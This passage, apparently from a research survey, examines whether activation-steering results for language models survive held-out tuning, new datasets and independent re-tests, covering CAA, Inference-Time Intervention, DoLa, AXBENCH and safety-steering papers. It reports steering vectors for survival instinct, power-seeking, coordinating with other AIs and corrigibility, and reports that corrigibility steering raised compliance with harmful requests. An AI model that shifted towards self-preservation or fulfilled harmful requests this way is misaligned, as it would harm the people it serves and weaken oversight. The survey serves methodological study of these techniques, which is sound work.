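A gain that repeats on held-out questions may still not come from the direction of the steering vector. To test this for sycophancy, Kelkar and colleagues compared a CAA vector built from examples of sycophancy with ready-made vectors for roles such as Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge. The model had to give opinions on philosophical questions after the user had stated a view.

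They chose each vector's strength on tuning questions. For each of five random seeds, they found the strength at which the vector's effect differed most, in the expected direction, from the effects of ten random vectors of the same size. They then used the most common of these strengths for all three test runs. Apart from the small overlap between seeds described earlier, the test questions were held out. They don't report scores for strengths tuned on the test questions, so their paper gives no estimate of how much the gains shrink.

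Their main measure is the log of the ratio of the agreeing answer's probability to the other answer's. On Qwen 3 32B, the CAA vector lowered it by 1.97. Ten random vectors at the same strength lowered it by 1.10 on average, or 56% as much, but their effects varied widely. On Gemma 2 27B, the CAA vector lowered it by 0.88 and the random vectors by 0.22 on average. Raj's random vectors, by contrast, had an average effect close to zero on all four models.

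Choosing the strength on held-out questions would not remove this part of the Qwen result. If adding almost any vector of that size makes Qwen less sycophantic, the gain will appear on new questions too. The gain would be real but weak evidence that the CAA vector represents sycophancy. The random vectors had less effect on another measure, lowering Qwen's share of sycophantic answers by 5.3 points, compared with 20.9 for CAA.

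The choice of measure also affects the paper's main comparison. Averaged over Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge, the role vectors achieved 68% of CAA's effect on Gemma and 98% on Qwen. Those figures use the log ratio, Kelkar and colleagues' primary measure. For the share of sycophantic answers, their results give 103% on Gemma and 62% on Qwen. The claim that role vectors do nearly as well as CAA on Qwen therefore depends on using the log ratio.

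Leaving out conditions had a smaller effect. Kelkar and colleagues moved two other critical roles, Scientist and Contrarian, to an appendix, partly because on Qwen they chose strengths that steer the model away from those roles. Including both roles lowers the average from 68% to 59% on Gemma and from 98% to 92% on Qwen. Splitting the questions into tuning and test sets would not have prevented either problem, because both come from choices about what to report after the strengths are fixed.

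### What three selection rules leave open

Three papers from late 2026, by Raj, by Hundia and colleagues, and by Tallini, Basile and colleagues, use different rules to choose a configuration without looking at the test questions. The third, *Locus*, uses a method called LocUS, which steers only the attention heads whose output best matches a list of words tied to the target, such as insults.

| Paper | Where to steer | How strongly to steer |
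|---|---|---|
| Tallini and colleagues | Heads that match the word list on training data | Best validation score among strengths that pass limits on text quality and knowledge |
| Hundia and colleagues | Layers where training activations separate most clearly | Best validation score, subject to a fluency check for open-ended answers |
| Raj | Layer with the largest effect on validation behaviour | Largest validation gain within a limit on lost ability |

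Tallini and colleagues tried ten strengths for LocUS and for plain steering. They excluded any strength that more than doubled perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. They also required the model to keep 99% of its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. These limits prevent a strength from being chosen just because it ruins the text, but the outcome depends on where the limits are set.

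On DeepSeek-7B, LocUS lowered the sycophancy score from 57.0 to 14.9, while plain steering lowered it to 41.5. LocUS also raised perplexity from 10.7 to 20.4, just under the limit, compared with 11.4 for plain steering. A limit of 1.5 times the original perplexity would probably have excluded the selected LocUS setting.

The search may also have been too narrow for the plain-steering baseline. When Tallini and colleagues built toxicity vectors from an outside collection of comments, plain steering on two of three models did best at the highest strength they tried, so an even stronger setting might have done better. For two other rival methods, they used the strength ranges from those methods' own papers. In about a third of the toxicity experiments, they also removed overly general words from the word list by hand, and they don't report whether they had seen results before doing so.

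Hundia and colleagues choose layers without running the steered model at all. They place each training activation on the line through the averages of the two groups, those that show the behaviour and those that don't. They then compute

d' = |m₁ − m₂| / √((v₁ + v₂)/2)

where m₁ and m₂ are the average positions of the two groups on that line, and v₁ and v₂ are their variances. A high d' means that the groups are far apart compared with the spread within each. *TopoSteer* (2026) proposes a different layer score that also needs no held-out steering runs.

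Using only the layer with the highest d' cuts the search from 110 steered runs to 5. On 50 yes/no questions, this reduces the false gain that chance could produce, if the runs were independent, from about 18 points to about 8. However, the smaller search sometimes finds a weaker configuration. In the multiple-choice experiments, the top layer achieved a median of 83% of the gain from the full search, and the best of the top three layers achieved 97%. Hallucination on Gemma was a clear exception, with 76% accuracy from the top three layers and 96% from the full search.

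Separate test questions can also show when steering fails. With Llama and sycophancy, the configuration from the top layer lowered test accuracy from 86% to 82%. The drop is only two questions out of 50, but a researcher who kept the best test score would probably never have reported it.

Hundia and colleagues didn't use the validation set for every choice. They took the range of layers from earlier papers and didn't test other cut-offs for the fluency check. They also compared three ways of building vectors for open-ended answers. The top layer achieved a median of 89% of the available gain when they averaged activations over the response, but only 33% when they used the last token. They report all three results, but anyone who adopts the best method and quotes its 89% has chosen the method by its test score.

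Raj's rule leaves the fewest choices open, because a failed test never leads to a new search. But it protects only the three benchmarks that Raj used to set the limit. With the 3-point limit, accuracy on grade-school math problems fell by 10 points on average, though that test had only 64 questions and the fall was statistically clear in 14 of 56 conditions. A different set of protected benchmarks could well have produced different strengths, so choosing the set after seeing such results would be another form of selection.

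## Do steering gains carry over to other datasets?

Steering gains often carry over to datasets that resemble the original, but they can vanish when both the questions and the form of the answers change. Few papers change only one of these, so a smaller gain on a new dataset may come from distribution shift, a different measure, or both. These two causes are easy to confuse, as an influential early transfer test shows.

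### How Inference-Time Intervention chose its settings

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) steered LLaMA-7B, an early open model, towards truthful answers. They used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Each question has several true and false reference answers, which gave them 5,918 question-answer pairs.

They first trained a probe, a simple classifier, on each attention head to tell true pairs from false ones by the head's activations. They ranked the heads by the probes' accuracy on pairs kept out of training. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3%. They then steered only the K highest-ranked heads, shifting the output x of each one while the model wrote:

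x' = x + ασθ

Here θ is the head's "truthful" direction, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, and α is the number of standard deviations to shift by. In most experiments, θ pointed from the average activation for false pairs to the average for true pairs.

Li and colleagues tried a range of values for K and α on 81 questions, a tenth of the benchmark, and chose K = 48 and α = 15. For most later results they used two-fold cross-validation. They split the questions in half, chose the heads and directions on one half, tested on the other, and then swapped.

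Cross-validation kept the test questions out of the data used to fit the directions, but K and α were tuned on 81 questions that remained in the benchmark. This can't have raised the overall score much. Even if the tuning inflated the score on those 81 questions by 15 points, the score on all 817 would rise by only about 1.5 points.

They also compared the cross-validated scores of four kinds of direction, including a random one, and used the winner in their other experiments. It scored 42.3, and the runner-up scored 34.8. With 817 questions, choosing the best of four useless directions would produce an apparent gain of about 1.8 points at most, so luck can't explain the 7.5-point lead.

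Testing on the same benchmark is a bigger limitation. TruthfulQA contains groups of very similar questions. For example, five questions describe a person called Elon who is not Elon Musk and ask for that person's last name. A random split will usually put some of these in each half, so the "held-out" half is not very different from the half used for tuning.

### Large gains at home, small gains elsewhere?

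The main score multiplies the share of answers that are true by the share that are informative, so a model can't do well just by replying "I have no comment". Steering raised this score from 32.5 to 65.1 for Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions. For LLaMA-7B itself, steering raised it from 30.5 to 43.5 when Li and colleagues used only 5% of the questions to build the intervention.

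Putting example questions and answers in the prompt worked better for LLaMA-7B, with a score of 49.5. Combining the examples with steering raised the score only to 51.4.

Li and colleagues then kept the directions and settings from TruthfulQA and tested LLaMA-7B on MMLU, Natural Questions (real Google queries) and TriviaQA. The gains were between 1.5 and 4.7 points, much smaller than the TruthfulQA gains of 13 points for LLaMA-7B and 33 for Alpaca.

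However, the new tests were all multiple-choice, and steering had barely improved multiple-choice answers on TruthfulQA either:

| Model and test | Measure | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, TruthfulQA | Written answers | 32.5 | 65.1 | 32.6 |
| Alpaca, TruthfulQA | Multiple choice | 27.8 | 31.9 | 4.1 |
| LLaMA-7B, TruthfulQA, 5% of questions used | Written answers | 30.5 | 43.5 | 13.0 |
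| LLaMA-7B, TruthfulQA, 5% of questions used | Multiple choice | 25.7 | 25.9 | 0.2 |
| LLaMA-7B, TruthfulQA, two-fold | Written answers | 30.5 | 42.3 | 11.8 |
| LLaMA-7B, TruthfulQA, two-fold | Multiple choice | 25.7 | 28.8 | 3.1 |
| LLaMA-7B, Natural Questions | Multiple choice | 46.6 | 51.3 | 4.7 |
| LLaMA-7B, TriviaQA | Multiple choice | 89.6 | 91.1 | 1.5 |
| LLaMA-7B, MMLU | Multiple choice | 35.7 | 40.2 | 4.5 |

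In percentage points, the multiple-choice gain was at least as large on Natural Questions and MMLU as on TruthfulQA. It was smaller on TriviaQA, but the model already answered nine out of ten questions correctly there. The share of wrong choices fell by 14% on TriviaQA, 9% on Natural Questions and 7% on MMLU, compared with 4% on TruthfulQA in the two-fold run.

These results are evidence of transfer, though the effect is small. Natural Questions has 3,610 questions, so a gain of 4.7 points is about four standard errors and unlikely to be luck. But the transfer tests didn't include a comparison with random directions, so they don't show that the gains came from a direction that represents truth.

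Li and colleagues didn't measure written answers on the new benchmarks, so their results don't show whether the much larger gain in written answers would carry over. That question needs re-tests by other groups. Li and colleagues argue that models often "know" the truth without stating it. If so, steering could improve what a model writes more than how it ranks answers, which would explain the gap between the two measures. Steering may also have partly changed the style of the written answers in ways that the grader rewards.

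### Weaknesses of TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA's automatic grader is fairly accurate. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) trained a version of GPT-3 on human ratings, and its ratings matched people's on 90 to 96% of answers from models left out of its training data. Li and colleagues had a person rate answers from LLaMA-7B with and without steering, without knowing which were which. The grader slightly overestimated truthfulness, but they saw no sign that it was biased towards steered answers.

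But some of the steered model's printed answers counted as true without answering the question correctly. One question describes a chess-playing software executive called Elon, whose last name is Gasper. The unsteered model's reply, "Elon Musk", counted as false, but the steered model's short biography of Elon Musk counted as true. When asked what Salieri did to Mozart, the steered model wrongly replied that Salieri was not a contemporary of Mozart, and this also counted as true. A few examples can't show how much of the gain comes from such errors, but they show that a longer answer can gain credit without being more correct.

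The multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA has a different problem. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2025) reports that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% accuracy without seeing the question. One trick is to pick the odd one out, because several of the wrong options are often rewordings of each other. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) responded with a new version of the test in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*. They point out that the trick works when a model sees all the options together, whereas the original scoring compares the probability that the model gives to each answer separately. Li and colleagues used the original scoring, so the trick probably doesn't explain their multiple-choice gains.

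Surface differences between TruthfulQA's correct and incorrect answers could also affect the probes. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) found that a classifier using only six surface features could often tell the two apart. They removed the pairs that contributed most to this pattern until the classifier did little better than chance. They report that this left 476 of 790 pairs and that the ranking of 14 models stayed largely the same.

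A probe trained on TruthfulQA's reference answers could rely on the same surface features while appearing to detect truth. Cross-validation would not reveal the mistake, because both halves of the benchmark share those features. Testing on other datasets is a better check, but two of the three that Li and colleagues used have a similar weakness. For Natural Questions and TriviaQA, the true answers came from the datasets while GPT-4 wrote the false ones, so the two kinds of answer may also differ in style. This particular problem does not affect the gain on MMLU.

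Some models may also have seen the questions in training. *BenchMarker* (2026), an audit of 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, found that 47% of the TruthfulQA questions it sampled were online. As with other leaked benchmarks, this is a bigger concern for raw scores than for steering gains.

### When only the prompt changes

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) changed only the instructions around the questions and kept the questions and the measure the same. They built CAA vectors for 40 datasets of two-choice questions, most of them about a model's personality or its attitude to risky behaviour. They tested the vectors on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, using validation questions to choose one layer for each model.

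They measured the log ratio of the two answers' probabilities, as Kelkar and colleagues did. They averaged it over the test questions at each of seven steering strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a straight line to the averages. The slope is the dataset's steerability, and a steep positive slope means that steering works well.

They then added text to the prompt that told the model to show more or less of the behaviour. In some tests, they built the vector with one of these instructions and applied it with the opposite one. Datasets that were easy to steer with the original prompt mostly remained easy to steer. The rank correlation between steerability before and after the change was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, where 1 means the order of the datasets is identical.

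A high rank correlation doesn't mean that the gains stayed the same size, since every gain could fall by half without changing the order. Steerability was in fact lower on average after the change, especially for Qwen. Tan and colleagues also compared each vector with one built for the new prompt:

relative steerability = (slope of the old vector on the new prompt) / (slope of the new vector on the new prompt)

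This ratio tended to be higher when the unsteered model behaved similarly under the two prompts, though the correlation between the ratio and the difference in behaviour was weak for Llama (−0.26) and moderate for Qwen (−0.46). This is a concern for safety because people usually want to steer a model when it would otherwise not behave as they want.

### Why an average gain may not carry over

The effect of steering also varies widely between questions in the same dataset. In several of Tan and colleagues' datasets, steering pushed the model away from the target answer on nearly half the questions.

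Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found the same pattern with Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets of this kind. They built each vector from 250 examples and tested it on 500 others. Steering shifted the model in the wrong direction on about a third of all test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. They took the layer from Tan and colleagues and generally used a strength of 1, so picking the best configuration on the test questions does not explain this result.

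A question counts as moving in the wrong direction if the log ratio falls at all, even if the model's answer stays the same. A vector with small, random effects would push about half of the questions the wrong way, so steering did roughly nothing useful on the worst datasets, rather than reliably backfiring.

The variation still matters for transfer, because the average gain depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a vector raises the log ratio by 3 on some questions and lowers it by 1 on others. The average gain is about 1.7 if the vector lowers the ratio on a third of a dataset's questions, but zero if it lowers the ratio on three-quarters of them, even though its effect on each kind of question is the same.

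Part of the variation comes from the answer format. Tan and colleagues balanced their training data so that the target answer was "A" as often as "B", and "Yes" as often as "No". Steering still often worked better toward one option than the other, and which option it favoured differed between datasets. A gain that depends on the target being the letter "B" has no obvious equivalent when the model answers in free text.

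The master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) examines two ways to predict from the training activations alone whether steering will succeed. A CAA vector is the average difference in activations between two matched answers, such as taking $10 now or $100 after a week, computed over many such pairs.

The first predictor is how closely the individual differences point in the same direction as their average. Braun measures this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The second predictor is d', the separation score that Hundia and colleagues used to choose layers. Higher values of each predictor went with larger effects and fewer questions pushed the wrong way.

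The evidence comes from one model and 36 multiple-choice datasets, and the two predictors are correlated. They predict success on new questions from the same dataset, not from a different one. Since datasets that steer well usually still steer well when the prompt changes, a low value is probably a bad sign for transfer, but a high value doesn't guarantee it.

Changing the training prompts did not solve the problem. Braun and colleagues compared seven prompt formats, which differed in whether they included instructions, worked examples or the answer itself. All seven worked on average and none was clearly best, even though the vectors they produced for the same behaviour could point in quite different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07.

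### From multiple choice to free answers

Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) report the clearest failure to transfer in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*. They built vectors from multiple-choice questions for nine targets, such as honesty, power-seeking and extraversion, and tested them on two Llama 3 models. Moderate steering increased the share of answers that matched the target on held-out questions from the same source.

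They then wrote 540 new questions that resemble what users might ask. Half present a choice between two options and half are open-ended, such as whether leaders should centralize decisions in a crisis. They had a judge model rate each answer for the target behaviour and coherence, then multiplied the two ratings to get a combined score. Steering made no obvious difference to this score, although the behaviour rating alone rose slightly with steering strength.

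As with Inference-Time Intervention, both the data and the measure changed. The original test counted choices between two answers, whereas the new one used a judge's ratings and penalized incoherent text. Steering could therefore increase the behaviour but leave the combined score flat if it also made the text worse. Scoring the old questions with the new judge would have helped separate the effect of the new data from that of the new measure. Even so, the result is discouraging for practical use, because users care about written answers that are coherent and differ in the intended way.

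### Training on some safety datasets and testing on others

Two papers from 2026 report much better transfer. In the first, *STR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues steered models to be more corrigible, meaning more willing to accept correction, which also made them more willing to help with harmful requests. The paper's transfer result is for protection against this side effect, not for corrigibility itself.

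Their method replaces one block of the model, at the layer where they steer, with a new network in which only a few units are active at a time. They train this network for three goals at once:

- Steering should still make the model more corrigible.
- The steered model should respond to harmful requests as the original model would.
- With steering off, the model should behave as it did before.

They then freeze the network and build an ordinary steering vector on top of it.

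The harmful requests used for training all came from the SALAD-Bench dataset. Yu and colleagues tested on other SALAD-Bench requests and on 1,073 requests from HarmBench, AdvBench and StrongREJECT, which they had not used for training or development. They used a strength of 2 throughout. The table gives the attack success rate for vectors trained only to increase corrigibility. This rate is the percentage of harmful requests that the model fulfilled, according to a judge model.

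| Model | Requests | No steering | Ordinary steering | Steering with STR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | SALAD-Bench | 4.6 | 36.1 | 5.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Three unseen datasets | 11.4 | 42.5 | 14.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | SALAD-Bench | 3.1 | 29.3 | 3.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Three unseen datasets | 10.9 | 35.0 | 12.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SALAD-Bench | 2.4 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Three unseen datasets | 17.2 | 20.4 | 15.4 |

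On the two Gemma models, STR removed 96% and 98% of the harm that steering added on SALAD-Bench, and 90% and 92% on the unseen datasets. This drop is small and may reflect a little selection as well as distribution shift, since the development data also came from SALAD-Bench. Steering added much less harm on Llama, so STR had less to remove.

However, the unseen datasets may not be very different from SALAD-Bench. They all consist of harmful requests, and Yu and colleagues don't report checking for requests that appear in both the training and test data. Protection still varied between datasets. On Gemma-3-4B, STR removed 97% of the added harm on AdvBench and StrongREJECT but 85% on HarmBench.

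The second paper, *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026), tests whether the intended effect itself carries over to other datasets. The researchers steered three models that write out their reasoning before answering. They wrote 20 safety principles, such as preventing physical harm, and built one steering direction for each from pairs of unsafe and safer responses to the same prompt. The prompts came from seven public sources.

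They don't apply all 20 directions to every prompt. For each principle, they check whether the model's current activation is closer to the average for unsafe responses or to the average for safe ones, and they add the direction only in the first case:

h' = h + α Σ gₖvₖ

Here vₖ is the direction for principle k, and gₖ is 1 if the activation is closer to the unsafe average and 0 otherwise.

They tested on 2,000 held-out prompts from the same seven sources and on prompts from four other sources. The table shows how much steering reduced the number of unsafe outputs.

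| Model | Reasoning, same sources | Reasoning, new sources | Final answer, same sources | Final answer, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 29% | 53% | 17% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44% | 38% | 44% | 45% |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 77% | 63% | 24% | 48% |

In four of the six comparisons, the reduction was larger on the new sources, and there is no sign that the gains generally collapse there. The new sources may contain more of the failures that steering can prevent, so the larger reductions don't show that the directions fit the new prompts better.

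Li, Hou and colleagues chose the steering strength and other settings using only 20 prompts per condition. On those prompts, the chosen settings reduced the unsafe rate from 60% to 15% for the 1.5B model (a 75% relative reduction) and from 80% to 40% for the 7B model (a 50% relative reduction). The 7B model's relative reduction was nearly as large on the larger sets, but the 1.5B model's was not. Choosing the settings on the small set may explain part of the difference, although that test also used a different scoring rule and prompts with a much higher unsafe rate.

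Using the same judges throughout makes the datasets easier to compare, but any judging errors can also carry over. The two judge models that scored the final tests also labelled the responses used to build the directions. Li, Hou and colleagues checked the judges against three people on 80 samples and found good agreement. In one experiment, however, steering over the first eight generated tokens gave the 7B model its largest safety gain, but the text was repetitive or off-topic. They rejected that setting after reading the outputs; the safety score alone would not have led them to do so.

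### What the more successful papers did differently

When they changed datasets, both of these papers kept the same task, responding to harmful requests, and the same type of measure, judge models' verdicts on whether the responses were safe. Hao and colleagues made a much larger change, from choosing between two answers to writing free text. The better transfer in these two papers is therefore likely due in part to an easier test.

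The behaviour Yu and colleagues targeted was probably also easier to transfer. They trained their network to preserve refusals the original model already produced, whereas Hao and colleagues tried to make models more extraverted or power-seeking than usual. This fits Tan and colleagues' finding that vectors carry over better when the model's normal behaviour is similar in both settings.

The methods may also have helped. Drawing prompts from seven sources should make a direction less likely to depend on the quirks of one dataset, but Li, Hou and colleagues don't compare this with training on a single source. They did test selective steering against applying all 20 directions to every prompt. Without selection, the drop in the 1.5B model's unsafe rate shrank from 45 percentage points to 5, and the 7B model's from 40 to 25. With 20 prompts, those differences are eight prompts and three, so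 only the first is reasonably strong evidence. Selective steering could plausibly address the problem Braun and colleagues describe, because it can skip some of the inputs that a vector would push the wrong way.

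## What do other researchers find when they test the same steering methods?

Other researchers usually confirm that steering can change a model's behaviour, but find that the size of the gain depends heavily on the model, the task and the form of the answer. Their results rarely show how much of the original gain came from selection, because most of them also changed the model, the task or the measure. The effort they put into tuning also varies widely, and poor tuning makes a method look worse than it is.

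### Contrastive Activation Addition

Several of these re-tests include CAA, which builds vectors from matched pairs of answers. To make the pairs, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, wrote each two-option question twice. One copy ended with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, and the other ended with the letter of the opposite answer. (The 2024 conference version lists the first author as Rimsky, the name that Hundia and colleagues cite.) They then averaged the difference in activations over N questions:

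v = (1/N) Σ [a(pᵢ, cᵢ⁺) − a(pᵢ, cᵢ⁻)]

Here pᵢ is a question, cᵢ⁺ and cᵢ⁻ are the two answer letters, and a is the activation at the letter's position in one layer. While the model writes its answer, the researchers add v times a multiplier at every position after the user's prompt.

They tested seven behaviours on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat, with 50 held-out questions for each behaviour. The table gives the average probability that the 13B model assigns to the answer showing the behaviour. The system prompt is an instruction to behave that way.

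| Behaviour | Neither | Vector only | System prompt only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Corrigibility | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

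The vector worked for six of the seven behaviours and slightly lowered sycophancy. It beat the system prompt on four.

Panickssery and colleagues chose the layer by testing every layer on the same 50 questions they used for their reported results. This is tuning on the evaluation set, but it probably inflated the results very little. In the 7B model, the effect peaked at or next to layer 13 for all the behaviours, which would be unlikely if the best layer were a matter of chance. They also used layer 13 for the 13B results above, although the best layer in that model was usually 14 or 15. Raj's later experiments also suggest little inflation, because the effect was almost as large on held-out questions.

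Whether CAA works in free text is less certain. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate written answers from 1 to 10 and concluded that the vectors also worked there for all seven behaviours.

### Outside multiple choice

In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) give an example of a corrigibility vector that failed when the answer options were removed. They told Llama 2 7B Chat never to let users change it, added the vector, and asked it to authorize a change to a more formal tone. The model authorized the change when it had options A and B to choose from, but when asked with no options, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorization.

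This is one sampled answer in each format, so it is weak evidence. In another of their examples, they steered the model towards short-sighted choices and it still wrote a far-sighted answer. But at the word that decided the answer, "latter" (the patient choice) and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39, so another sample could easily have gone the other way.

Their main experiment avoids this problem by measuring probabilities. They took 50 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviours from Panickssery and colleagues, and had GPT-4 write one answer to each prompt that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. They measured how steering changed each answer's log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the text. To focus on the hard cases, they looked first at the quarter of wanted answers that the unsteered model found least likely and the quarter of unwanted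 answers that it found most likely.

Positive numbers in this table are always good. They measure how far the rescaled log-likelihood rose for wanted answers and fell for unwanted ones.

| Method and target | Wanted, hardest 25% | Unwanted, hardest 25% | Wanted, hardest 75% | Unwanted, hardest 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference-Time Intervention, truthfulness | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| CAA, away from hallucination | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
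| CAA, towards hallucination | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| CAA, corrigibility | −0.01 | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.003 |
| CAA, short-sightedness | −0.02 | 0.05 | −0.03 | 0.05 |

Inference-Time Intervention did best in the hardest quarter, where it widened the gap between wanted and unwanted answers by 0.16, compared with 0.07 for CAA steering away from hallucination and 0.03 for the other three CAA vectors. The short-sightedness vector made both kinds of answer less likely, so some of its effect may have come from disrupting the model in general.

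The result for Inference-Time Intervention is encouraging because its inventors tuned it on TruthfulQA and these prompts came from elsewhere. But it shows a change only in which answers the model prefers, not in the text it generates.

Pres and colleagues conclude that some interventions are less effective than previously reported. Their results don't show how much less effective, because the original paper used different measures, namely probabilities of answer letters and ratings from 1 to 10. The hardest quarter also contains only about a dozen answers of each kind, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little. They acknowledge that GPT-4's answers may be unlike anything Llama would write.

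### On other models

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test across models. It examines three methods related to steering vectors but with different aims.

DoLa is meant to make answers more factual without adding a vector. It compares the model's next-word probabilities at the last layer with those at an earlier layer, and favours words whose probability rose. The original paper reported results only for the first Llama family. Da Silva and colleagues tried ten models on TruthfulQA and found that strict multiple-choice accuracy rose in two, stayed the same in five and fell in three. It rose from 26% to 32% in the original Llama 7B and from 23% to 26% in Pythia 6.9B. On FACTOR, a second test of factual accuracy, Llama 7B gained 5 points, no other model gained more than 1, and Pythia lost 3.

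They also found a scoring error in the original DoLa results. The scoring treated the differences between layers as log-probabilities without first converting them into a proper distribution, which can raise or lower an answer's score because of its length. On a TruthfulQA score that credits probability placed on any correct answer, the published gain for Llama 7B was 23 points, from 0.41 to 0.64. With correct scoring, the gain was 11 points.

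DoLa's failure on newer models may come from its assumption that factual knowledge builds up gradually over the layers. When Da Silva and colleagues tracked the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers, both stayed low and then rose sharply at the same layer. Comparing the last layer with an early one therefore does little to identify the correct answer.

A model that sees several pairs of countries and capitals in its prompt will usually continue the pattern. Function vectors and task vectors are meant to store such a pattern so that the model can follow it without examples. Researchers make a function vector by adding up the average outputs of the attention heads that matter most for the task. A task vector is the activation at one layer after the model has read the examples.

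Da Silva and colleagues tested 36 models on 11 tasks, such as giving antonyms and translating words. They compared each result with the same model's accuracy when its prompt contained five examples. The table shows how many combinations of model and task reached a given share of that accuracy.

| Share of five-example accuracy | Function vectors, default settings | Function vectors, full search | Task vectors |
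|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 47% | 76% | 69% |
| At least 75% | 37% | 68% | 54% |
| At least 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| At least 100% | 12% | 28% | 16% |

These are not safety tasks, and the models were all base or chat models available by early 2025. But the results show that generalizing from a few models is risky. Some methods were more dependable than the averages suggest. For example, Da Silva and colleagues tested task vectors on seven models with at least 13 billion parameters, and the method worked reasonably well on all of them.

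### Compared with prompting and finetuning

A steering method that works may still be worse than asking the model to behave differently. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *AXBENCH*, using 500 concepts for each of four combinations of model and layer. Each method was used to get the model to work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to ordinary instructions.

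A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three:

S = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

The score is zero if any of its three components is zero, so a method can't do well by filling the answer with the concept and ignoring the question. For each concept, Wu and colleagues sampled ten instructions, used five to choose among 14 steering strengths, and reported the score on the other five.

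| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Average of four settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (finetuning) | 0.701 | 0.777 | 0.741 |
| LoRA (finetuning) | 0.637 | 0.602 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained steering vector) | 0.633 | 0.630 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.322 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.177 | 0.191 | 0.165 |

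The difference-in-means vector is the method most similar to CAA, but it is computed from whole responses with and without the concept, while CAA uses answer letters. The last row uses features from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to split activations into interpretable parts. Full finetuning scored 0.676, but Wu and colleagues ran it only on the smaller model and 20 concepts.

Prompting clearly did best on the larger model, while the CAA vector often did better than the system prompt on Llama 2. The tasks differ too much for these results to contradict each other. Picking one of two letters, as in the CAA test, requires no fluent text, so steering strong enough to ruin an essay may do no harm there. Wu and colleagues also had a language model write a prompt for each concept, so their prompts may have been better.

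The paper that introduced the benchmark also introduced ReFT-r1, so ReFT-r1's score is not an independent test. A more basic limitation is that getting a model to mention a bridge is very different from making it more honest. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026), object that the benchmark rewards responses for including the concept even when it is irrelevant to the question, and that it has no clear measure of unwanted changes.

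### One strength for every condition

In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) chose one steering strength for each method and model on held-out calibration questions and kept it for every later test, because real users don't retune a steering vector each time someone rewords a prompt. All the tests were multiple-choice. The stress tests included a system prompt that gives the model a role, different labels for the options, and questions encoded in Base64, which turns text into letters and digits.

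The table shows the average probability of the target answer with CAA.

| Model and behaviour | Unsteered | CAA | CAA, role prompt | CAA, Base64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, hallucination | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat, hallucination | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hallucination | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-7B, hallucination | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
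| Llama-2-7B-Chat, refusal | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat, refusal | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, refusal | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-7B, refusal | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.48 |

On ordinary questions, CAA raised the probability in all eight cases, by 4 to 19 points. Two of the cases use the same method, model, behaviour and multiplier as the original paper, which allows an unusually direct comparison. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, the gain for refusal was 8 points in both papers, but the gain for hallucination was 24 points in the original and 7 in the re-test.

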